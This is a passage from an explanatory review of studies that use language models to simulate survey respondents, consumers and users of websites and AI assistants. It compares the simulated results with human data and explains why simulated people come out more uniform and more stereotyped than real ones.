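Researchers can also train a model further on people's responses in past experiments, rather than rewriting the prompt. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gathered 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. In new studies, a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better after training on these responses than before, and 13% better than the general-purpose GPT-4o. The improvement is in realism, however, and Li and Ji's findings show that matching the distribution of answers more closely doesn't guarantee better estimates of an experiment's effects.

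The most debated model of this kind is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what participants do in psychology experiments, using a large collection of human results called Psych-101. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents it as "a foundation model of human cognition", and critics mostly object to the word "cognition". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think, and that the same method could model any data with regular patterns, including data that don't come from people. It concludes that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same answers for entirely different reasons. It argues that matching people's answers supports claims about cognition only if you assume that behaving like a mind is enough to count as one, and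 that Centaur's proponents don't defend this assumption.

These are strong objections to using Centaur to explain how people think. They matter less to a ministry that only needs an accurate prediction of which leaflet will work. But a theory of why a leaflet works gives some reason to expect the same effect in a new setting. Without such a theory, only a test in the new setting can show whether the model's predictions hold there.

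### The Colgate study

Companies run a similar comparison when they test product ideas. They show each idea to a group of consumers, ask how likely they are to buy it on a scale from 1 to 5, and develop the ideas with the highest averages. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) simulated 57 such surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 American respondents. The researchers work at PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive.

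When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash directly for a number, the models nearly always answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Most real consumers answered 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues describe 3 as a "safe" answer and attribute the pattern to how the question was asked, not to what the models know about consumers. Prompting the models to use the top of the scale made the distributions a little more realistic but the product rankings worse.

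Their solution is to let the simulated consumer answer in words and convert the words into a rating:

1. The model receives a consumer's demographic details and an image describing the product, and writes a short reply, such as that it would probably buy the product because it's easy to use.
2. Another model turns the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, from very unlikely to buy to very likely.
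3. The software measures how similar the reply is to each statement.
4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum gives 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, for an average rating of 3.96. Without the subtraction, each rating would get between 18% and 22%, and every reply would look almost the same. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

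The table shows how closely the simulated rating distributions matched the real ones (1 means identical) and how well the simulation ranked the products, as a percentage of the human benchmark.

| Method | Match with the distribution | Product ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct rating | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, written reply that GPT-4o then rates | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, written reply and text similarity | 0.88 | 90% |
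| Gemini, text similarity | 0.80 | 92% |
| Gemini, text similarity, no demographic details | 0.91 | 50% |

The last row also shows realism without accurate contrasts. With no details about the consumer, Gemini rated nearly everything favorably, as real consumers do, but its ratings poorly predicted which products consumers liked more.

Maier and colleagues describe the 90% as a share of "human test–retest reliability", but no consumer answered twice. They randomly split each survey's respondents in half 2,000 times, measured how well the two halves' product averages correlated, and divided the simulation's correlation with one half by that figure. This makes the score generous, because sampling noise in both halves lowers the figure they divided by. If the halves had a correlation of 0.64, a perfect forecast of each product's true average would have a correlation of 0.80 with one half and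 score 125%. A simulation that scored 90% would then have only 72% of the perfect forecast's score.

The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they say they don't know how well the statements would work on others. In a single test on a different question, which asked how relevant the product was, the method scored 82% with new statements, while having the model rate its own reply scored 91%. A conventional statistical model did much worse on purchase intent, scoring 65%, even though it had learned from real answers about half of the products.

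The simulated averages were much more spread out than the real ones, which clustered around 4.0. Maier and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes weak ideas easier to spot. The wider spread could also be the same exaggeration that GPT-4 showed in survey experiments. If so, a company would overestimate how much it gains by choosing the winning idea.

### Intention and purchase

The human benchmark in the Colgate study is what people say they would buy. Survey respondents can say yes without spending money, whereas shoppers have a budget, a usual brand and a shelf of competing products. If 57 new products all average about 4 out of 5, the ratings can't be a direct forecast of sales. Maier and colleagues compared their simulation only with the survey answers, and they note that it can't capture budgets or exposure to marketing. Even if it scored 100% on that comparison, it would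 predict sales only as well as the survey does.

Simulations may be worse than surveys at predicting what people do, because they link beliefs and actions too closely. In Li and Ji's human data, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with action on it. In the simulated data, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about environmental values. Rewriting a message to argue the opposite generally lowered its simulated effect on attitudes, as it should, but did not consistently change its simulated effect on action. The Columbia twins also answered oddly when a product was free. At other prices, they were less likely to buy as the price went up, as real people are.

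Some evidence suggests that models can forecast real behaviour. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings. Accuracy was lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 276 experiments came from well-known economics publications, so some of the results may have been in the training data.

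A company could test simulated ratings directly by comparing them with the later sales of products it launched at similar prices and with similar advertising. The test would leave out most ideas that consumers rated poorly, because companies usually don't launch them and nobody can know how well they would have sold.

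## Can simulated users test products and AI assistants?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers who wanted an AI assistant to book flights or change orders. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time. When language models played the customers in the same 165 tasks, the assistant did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

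Companies also have simulated users click through websites and apps to find usability problems. Both jobs are harder to simulate than a survey answer, because the user takes many steps and an unrealistic early step affects all the later ones.

### Sixty simulated shoppers

In a usability test, a researcher gives people a task and watches where they struggle. *UXAGENT* (2025) describes a system that runs such tests with language models. In its main demonstration, 60 simulated shoppers tried to buy a jacket.

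1. The researcher writes one example persona and chooses the mix of people she wants. The software draws a gender and an income bracket from that mix, and a language model writes a matching persona in the style of an earlier one.
2. Each simulated shopper receives the goal "buy a jacket" and starts on WebArena, an open-source shopping site for testing web software.
3. The software turns the web page into simplified text and lists everything the shopper can click or type in.
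4. The model describes the page, updates its plan and picks an action, such as clicking, typing, going back or leaving. A slower process runs alongside, reflecting on what has happened so far and adding stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind.
5. The software carries out the action in a real browser, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the shopper buys something or leaves.

The shopper's notes pile up quickly, so the software scores each one by its importance to the goal, its relevance to the current step and how recent it is, and gives the model only the highest-scoring ones.

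Of the 60 shoppers, 45 bought a jacket, and the average session took about nine actions. The researcher can replay each session, read the model's reasoning and interview the simulated shopper in a chat window.

Nobody compared these sessions with real shoppers. Five user-experience researchers each spent about 40 minutes with the results and rated them, on average, 3.0 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. Most noticed that simulated non-binary shoppers bought less often than others. One suspected that the shop had few unisex jackets, and found a log in which a non-binary shopper searched for a "unisex jacket", opened a women's jacket and bought nothing. A designer can easily check the shop's stock, but the log doesn't show that real non-binary customers would leave without buying, because the model generated the persona's reaction. The same researcher looked for a pattern among shoppers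 named Jake, although the software had generated the names at random.

*UXAgent* recommends using its system to rehearse a study with people, not to replace one. One of the five UX researchers who evaluated the system noticed that the study counted shoppers' actions without sorting them by type, which is easy to fix before recruiting anyone.

### What AgentA/B checked against real customers

Companies often choose between two designs with an A/B test, which randomly shows some visitors the old version and others the new one. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), several of them at Amazon, interviewed six people who run such tests. The interviewees said that a feature usually takes three months to over a year to go from idea to decision, and that teams compete for visitors to test on. The researchers built a system that runs the test on simulated shoppers first.

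One test used the list of filters beside Amazon's search results. Of 1,000 simulated shoppers, half saw the full list and half saw a shorter one without the less relevant filters. Amazon tested the same change on about 2 million real customers. The table shows averages per session.

| | Real customers, full list | Simulated shoppers, full list | Simulated shoppers, short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
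| Clicks on products | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Clicks on filters | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

For the short list, the paper reports only that the simulated results pointed in the same direction as the human ones, which random guessing would achieve half the time. It gives no figures for real customers who saw that list, so its numerical check covers how people used the old design but not how much the new design changed their behaviour.

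The simulated shoppers bought more often than real customers, and about 10% of their actions were clicks on filters, compared with 2% for real customers. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the two groups as similar in their purchases and use of filters. In a test, a change to the list of filters could affect the simulated shoppers far more than real customers.

The simulated effect is also weak. The short list led to 414 purchases and the full list to 403, out of 500 sessions each. Lu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.51. However, a standard test on those counts gives about 0.8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting such a difference would require nearly 5,000 simulated shoppers per design. As with synthetic polls, the extra shoppers would reduce only the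 chance error.

Lu and colleagues also report that simulated older and male customers spent more with the short list and that younger ones spent less. They again say this pattern matches the human test, but they don't give the human figures. They present the system as a way to try out designs before testing them with real customers.

### A model plays the customer

To evaluate an AI assistant that talks to customers, developers need someone to play the customer. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, uses a language model for this in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

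In an example task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The customer model is told its goal and any constraints. The assistant doesn't see this instruction, but it has the airline's rules and tools for searching and changing the booking database. After the two exchange messages, software checks whether the database exactly matches the state a correct booking would produce, and whether the assistant's messages contained all the information the customer needed. The assistant scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The benchmark result is the share of tasks with a score of 1.

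The customer's behaviour affects how hard the task is. The assistant only has to make the booking if the customer opens with a name, travel date, fare class and payment method, but it has to work out what to ask if the customer writes "need to get to seattle".

### 31 simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues recruited three separate groups of people to role-play the customer, and each group covered all 165 tasks. The participants saw the same kind of instruction as the customer model. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer, including four trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour. The assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table compares GPT-4o's messages as the customer with those of the human participants.

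| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also gave more information at once. UserLM-8B, one of the four specialised models, averaged 4.8 identifying details, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, for example by calling it ridiculous not to waive a fee, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest an alternative. The researchers counted these reactions by searching all messages for certain words and patterns, so the counts don't show how customers responded to any particular mistake.

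Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them measure behaviour in the conversation, one measures how often the assistant succeeds and one measures the customer's ratings. For each behaviour, the similarity between the simulated figure M and the human figure H is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The four specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1.

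The index gives equal weight to measures that matter for different purposes. Much of the gap between simulators and people comes from style, where the models in the paper's main table scored between 22 and 61, compared with 87 for people. Several simulators came much closer to people on outcomes. To measure outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the assistant's success rates with simulated customers and with people at each level. The average difference was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, 10.2 for GPT-5 and 22 for one specialised model, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. A company that only wants a success rate could therefore do quite well with the right simulator, but it needs human conversations to identify it.

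The ratings were further off. People and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations on short scales. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for the assistant's human-likeness, which is over half the length of the scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the assistant again. But its ratings for task completion were slightly lower.

Neither simulated ratings nor τ-bench's automatic score matched what people thought of the service. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a score of 0 to be successful, and a third of those with a score of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The automatic score can be wrong because some tasks have more than one acceptable solution and the software accepts only one. People can also be wrong, for example when a customer doesn't notice that the assistant booked the wrong fare. Other researchers have also found errors in τ-bench's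 tasks.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make the simulation worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in success rates rose from 18 points to 29.

### Which customers the simulators resemble

All of Zhou and colleagues' participants came from one mostly English-speaking US population. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

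The first experiment changed only the model that played the customer, on all 115 retail tasks. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that updated its simulator between tests of two versions of its assistant could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

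The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. For the comparison with people, they then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate on these tasks averages 50%. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The last column shows how far the simulated success rate was from the real one, averaged over the six levels of difficulty.

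| Group | Assistant's success with this group | Average error of the simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
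| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The simulated customers represented its speakers worst overall, though among people aged 18 to 34 they represented AAVE speakers and Indians equally badly. The assistant succeeded less often for AAVE speakers than for speakers of Standard American English, and this gap grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, it succeeded with 33.4% of tasks for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for Standard American English speakers, although that AAVE group had only 22 people. The gap between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

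Some of the error in the last column would exist even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. An assistant that can do a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the tasks in the "0%" level are possible. People would therefore do better on these tasks than the label suggests, and US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. But the study compared every group with the same simulated results on the same 18 tasks, so this can't explain why the error is larger for AAVE speakers.

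The reasons tasks failed also differed between simulated customers and people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, the assistant was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the assistant was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%, often because people misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. Developers who read only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's execution and see too few cases in which it needs to help a confused customer.

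### Shoppers, planners and editors

Simulated users can match a group's success rate without doing what any particular person would do. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) compared people with their digital twins on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Forty people each used it for two tasks, such as choosing a monitor or an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers built a twin of each person from a survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, and the twins repeated the tasks using UXAgent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

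The paper reports an F1 score of 0.9 for how well the twins' decisions to buy or not matched people's. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the simulation predicted, and a perfect score is 1. But every participant chose a product, so a program that always buys would have scored 1. The twin and the person picked the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Twins and people exchanged about the same number of messages with Rufus, but the twins clicked on more of its recommendations.

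Most of the twins' average ratings didn't differ significantly from people's, and people were more satisfied than the twins with the products they had chosen. The paper contradicts itself on whether people or twins more strongly preferred Rufus over ordinary search. The written comments differed more than the ratings. Some people complained that Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them unsuitable clothes, or that they could see fewer products than in an ordinary search. The twins rarely mentioned any frustration, so designers relying on them alone would have missed the most useful complaints.

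Simulated users were even more agreeable in a larger study of people asking AI assistants for help with travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations with human users and 1,856 with simulated ones. Length is in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

| | People | Simulated users |
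|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Wrote politely | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Average length of a message | 37 tokens | 178 tokens |

Most people gave no feedback. The simulated users' satisfaction is also a poor measure of the quality of the advice. For recipes, they rated the variety of the suggestions at 1.59 out of 2, while human annotators who read the same conversations rated it 0.65.

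People also reported more hallucinations (false information made up by the assistant). Wang and colleagues suggest that people ask for more specific details, such as weather forecasts and web links, which the assistant is more likely to invent. The study's design may also explain part of the difference. People talked to assistants from several companies and flagged false information themselves, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models and annotators flagged the false information in their conversations.

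Differences in behaviour between simulated and real users matter most if they change which product looks better. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found a case where they did. They tested software that summarises articles for a particular audience, such as children watching TV, and lets the user edit the result. One version always writes a generic summary. Two others learn from the user's earlier edits, one by copying examples and the other by keeping a list of preferences. The less the user has to change, the better the software has done.

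When GPT-4o played the user, both learning versions beat the generic one after a single edit. When people were the users, the version that copies examples showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The version with the list improved, but only eight people used it, and they seemed to just delete sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither version was worth the extra computing, the opposite of what the simulation had suggested.

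GPT-4o was probably an easier user to learn from because its edits were more consistent and more extreme. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. People often made only the minimum changes.

The human result is weak evidence too. Only 30 of the 76 recruits remained in the analysis, with 8 to 13 people per version, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. Some real customers would do the same because they are satisfied or in a hurry.

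### Broken buttons and satisfied customers

Simulated users are well suited to finding reproducible faults early, because false alarms take little effort to rule out. If a simulated shopper reports that the "Pay now" button does nothing, the designer can click it and see. The shopper doesn't need to behave like a person, because the fault is in the website and anyone can reproduce it. The same applies to a search that returns no results or an assistant that cancels the wrong order.

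A simulated test that finds no faults is less informative than one that finds some. UXAgent's simulated shoppers read a simplified version of the page without its visual styling, so they can't tell that a button is pale grey on white. The software also gives each button a descriptive name and lets developers relabel parts of the page to make them clearer to the model. A simulated shopper might therefore easily find a button that people overlook.

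Simulations are also a poor guide to whether people will understand a product, because language models are trained on text about almost everything. In Wang and colleagues' study, people usually asked more specific questions than simulated users did, but simulated users asked the more specific questions when the task was learning a new skill. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to ask detailed questions about a subject they don't know. An assistant for beginners has to handle vague questions, which simulated beginners would rarely ask.

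Learning from a simulation whether people like a product is even harder, given how much GPT-5.1 overestimated people's willingness to use the assistant again. The human answers about future use are also only intentions, like the purchase intentions in the Colgate study, and none of these studies followed people after the session to see whether they came back.

Simulated users are most useful for repeated comparisons. A company can run the same simulated customers against its assistant every night, and if the success rate drops from 75% to 50% after an update, the update has probably broken something. The company should keep the prompt and the model that plays the customers the same between runs. Seshadri and colleagues also recommend reporting results from several customer models.

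It is less clear whether simulated customers can identify the better of two working assistants. If they make both assistants look better by the same amount, the errors might cancel. But a polite customer who volunteers every detail probably helps an assistant that asks poor questions more than one that asks good ones. Zhou and colleagues used a single assistant in all their human conversations, as did Seshadri and colleagues, so neither study tested this. In the one small study here that reports results for competing versions with both people and simulated users, the two sets of results disagreed.

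Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to check whether the ranking stays the same. If an assistant completes 75% of simulated requests, the company still needs to test it with people to find out whether it will serve 75% of customers, whether it works as well for AAVE speakers as for others, and whether customers understand it and want to use it again.

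## Why are simulated people more uniform and more stereotyped than real ones?

Pew's doubles agreed with their own party more than real party members do, and almost every simulated user of an AI assistant wrote politely. In both cases, simulated people of the same kind were too similar to one another. Several studies from 2026 measure how much less simulated people vary than real ones, and most find that simulated people also follow their group's stereotype.

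### Variation between groups and within them

Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods of equal size. In the north, 60% of residents answer yes to a question, and in the south, 40% do. A simulation produces 95% and 5%. The total for the town is 50% either way, but the simulation widens the gap between the neighbourhoods from 20 points to 90. It also makes the north nearly unanimous, cutting the share of residents who say no from 40% to 5%.

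To measure this, count yes as 1 and no as 0. The variance of the answers (their average squared distance from the overall average) has two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

The variance between groups measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average, and the variance within groups measures how much members of the same group differ from one another. The between-group share of the total variance is called η² (eta squared). Among the real residents, each neighbourhood's average is 0.1 away from the town's 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each neighbourhood is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

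| | North | South | Town | Variance between | Variance within | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Simulation | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 81% |

A simulation over-determines answers when a person's group or traits predict them much better than they do in real life, as in the second row. Variance compression is a separate fault, in which simulated answers differ less from one another overall than real ones do. The second row doesn't show it, because the total variance is 0.25 in both rows. If 95% of both simulated neighbourhoods said yes, the answers would be compressed but not over-determined, with a total variance of about 0.05 and an η² of zero.

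### How much the profile decides

Suchecki and Florès measured both faults with the European Social Survey. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 answers about personal values, such as how important it is to follow rules. For each person, the models then answered 15 attitude questions that the person had answered in the survey. The researchers measured how well a simple statistical model could predict the answers from the profiles. The table sets the variance of people's real answers to 1.

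| | Variance the profile predicts | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The profile accounted for two to three times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, while the remaining variation was less than a third of that in the real answers. GPT-5-mini also reduced total variation much more than Gemini did.

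Which of the two faults is greater depends on the question. On whether children should learn obedience, the profiles alone produced more variation in the simulated answers than there was in people's answers overall. On interest in politics, the simulated answers bunched together. Among GPT-5-mini's respondents, 89% said they were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people. A fifth of people said they were "not at all interested", but almost no simulated respondents did.

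Noise in people's answers also makes them harder to predict, but Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the whole gap. That much noise seems unlikely, because participants in Park's study repeated their survey answers about 80% of the time.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same fault in two other surveys, using ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Two models from Anthropic and two from Meta answered as real respondents, based on demographic profiles. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. In each of seven political groups, between 13% and 24% of real people have a great deal of confidence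 in banks, so a bank that relied on the simulation would greatly overestimate the political divide.

Stronger group differences didn't make the models better at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared the models with four methods that use no language model, fitted to half of the real respondents and tested on the other half. One was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table and the best language model were both right 58.9% of the time, while a standard statistical model was right 62.2% of the time. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the language models 17% to 28%.

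The study also tested a common use of synthetic respondents, finding the group with the strongest view on a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. These figures probably overstate the model's errors, because the human results come from the full surveys while the simulated ones come from only about 100 respondents per question, and small samples exaggerate group differences. If 100 people are split into seven groups that don't differ at all, the groups will still seem to explain about 6% of the variation by chance. The typical excess on the American questions was 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance could account for much of it, although not for a figure like 67%. The problem is worse when about 90 respondents are spread over dozens of countries. The European study is stronger evidence because it compares the same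 14,000 people with their simulated versions.

Language models exaggerated racial and gender differences in musical taste in a study by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Tastes without distinction*. The study used a 2012 US survey in which 9,249 people said whether they liked each of 17 genres. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 together simulated each person's answers 60 times. Among people with similar age, income and other traits, white respondents were about 4 points less likely than others to like reggae in the survey, and about 40 points less likely in the simulations. Women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals in the survey, and 56 points more likely in the simulations.

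The simulations also lost or reversed real differences that don't fit a stereotype. Real women liked country music more than real men did by 5 points, but this gap almost disappeared in the simulations. Real white respondents were somewhat more likely to like pop, and the simulations reversed this. Income was almost unrelated to liking classical music or jazz among real respondents, but richer simulated people liked both more. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to the class hierarchy of taste in the mid-20th century.

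Simulations don't always exaggerate group differences, and some get them about right. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a 68-question workplace survey as 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees who had taken it, then changed one fact in each profile and asked again. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, and real managers and non-managers differ by 0.46. Switching between university and secondary education moved them by 0.33. The real difference was 0.44, though that figure rests on only 15 people with secondary education. Changing the person's sex moved the answers by 0.06, and real men and women didn't differ reliably. Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were closer to an even split than real ones.

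But a simulation can get the gap between two groups right and still over-determine answers, if the members of each group are too similar. For two groups of equal size whose averages are d apart, with a standard deviation of s within each group,

η² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + s²)

Group membership explains 5% of the variation when the gap between groups is 0.46 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, but 19% when the gap is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The typical model in the Lithuanian audit had about half the human spread on individual questions about engagement and performance.

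### Answers that fit together too neatly

Real people hold odd combinations of views. To measure how many independent patterns the answers contain, Suchecki and Florès used the participation ratio, which they calculated from the correlations between the 15 questions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²)

Each λ (an eigenvalue of the correlation table) is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of answers. For two questions with correlation r, the formula becomes 2 / (1 + r²). The result is 2 if the answers are unrelated, 1.6 if r is 0.5 and 1 if one answer fully determines the other. For the 15 questions, the participation ratio was 9.67 for people's answers, 5.03 for Gemini's and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's. If you know a few of a synthetic respondent's answers, you can therefore guess the others more easily than you could for a person.

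Simulations can also link the wrong preferences. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one music genre goes with liking another, for all 136 pairs of genres. The average strength was almost the same for people (0.26) and simulations (0.25), but the strengths of individual pairs were nearly unrelated between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.06. Among people, liking the blues goes with liking classic rock (0.40), but in the simulations it barely does (0.04). Hip-hop and bluegrass show the reverse, with almost no connection among people (0.07) and a strong one in the simulations (0.61).

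A researcher who studies relationships between answers would therefore reach wrong conclusions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a formula to each model's simulated employees that predicts work performance from engagement and attitudes to change. They then used it to predict the performance that real employees had reported. They scored each formula with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the formula / squared errors of guessing the average for everyone)

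A formula fitted to some real employees predicted results for others with an R² of 0.28. Formulas fitted to simulated employees had an average R² of −0.14. Only four of the 37 models matched the human 0.28, and for 20 of them R² was negative, meaning that guessing the average would have been more accurate. One likely reason is that the simulated relationships were too strong. The effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.16 among people and 0.42 for the median model.

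### What causes the distortion?

Researchers have suggested several causes, but they have tested only some of them by changing the suspected cause and measuring the result.

The simplest explanation is that models choose the most likely answer, which may be why Pew's simulated respondents were too united. Chen and colleagues tested this by running the same profiles with two prompts, one asking for a single answer and the other for the probability of every answer. Asking for probabilities largely corrected the overall distribution of answers. On a measure where 0 means that the simulated and real distributions are identical, the distance on the American questions fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But the profiles still determined the answers too strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical excess on these questions rose from 8 points to 10, while the larger Llama model's fell from 5 to 3. The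 probabilities themselves therefore seem to depend too much on the profile.

Asking a model the same question again restores little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer every question three times for each of 1,000 profiles. Two runs gave the same answer 70.5% of the time, and the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the profiles don't explain.

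The same researchers tested a possible cause they call semantic anchoring, in which the model relies on whichever part of the profile is closest in meaning to the question. Asked about personal responsibility for climate change, GPT-5-mini relied mostly on how much the person cares for nature, which accounted for 62% of what the profile predicted. Among people, it accounted for 25%, and the country they live in mattered more. When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question, about half of the variation the profile produced disappeared, and the model relied on a few of the remaining facts instead. This confirms that the answers depend heavily on a few facts, but it doesn't explain why the model gives them so much weight. This dependence may explain the low participation ratio, since answers to many questions would vary together if they were based on the same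 few values.

Training for helpfulness and safety is a plausible cause, but the evidence is only indirect. Suchecki and Florès cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2024), in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied than training on example answers did. That experiment didn't simulate survey respondents. Both models in the European study also gave more socially approved answers than people did, such as reporting more worry about climate change and more interest in politics, but the researchers don't claim that training caused this.

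Ma and colleagues suspect that simulated people like so much music because models are trained to be agreeable. Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked 40% to 46%. Between 95% and 99% of simulated respondents liked classic rock, compared with 51% of people. The Lithuanian audit gives this explanation only weak support. Of the 37 models, 29 tended to agree with statements more than people did, regardless of content, but the average difference was 0.24 standard deviations. The models had a stronger tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. A direct test would have the same model answer as the same people before and after this training.

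Another possibility is that models learn about a group from text written by outsiders. Angelina Wang, an AI researcher at Cornell, found that models portray marginalised groups as outsiders see them. She told Mother Jones that this is like a film about Black people that "only had white writers and even white actors". James Bisbee, a political scientist who has compared ChatGPT's survey answers with people's, told the magazine that simulated answers are too polarised because partisanship dominates the internet text models learn from. Ma and colleagues add that writers often say opera is for the elite or hip-hop for the young, but rarely record what ordinary people listen to.

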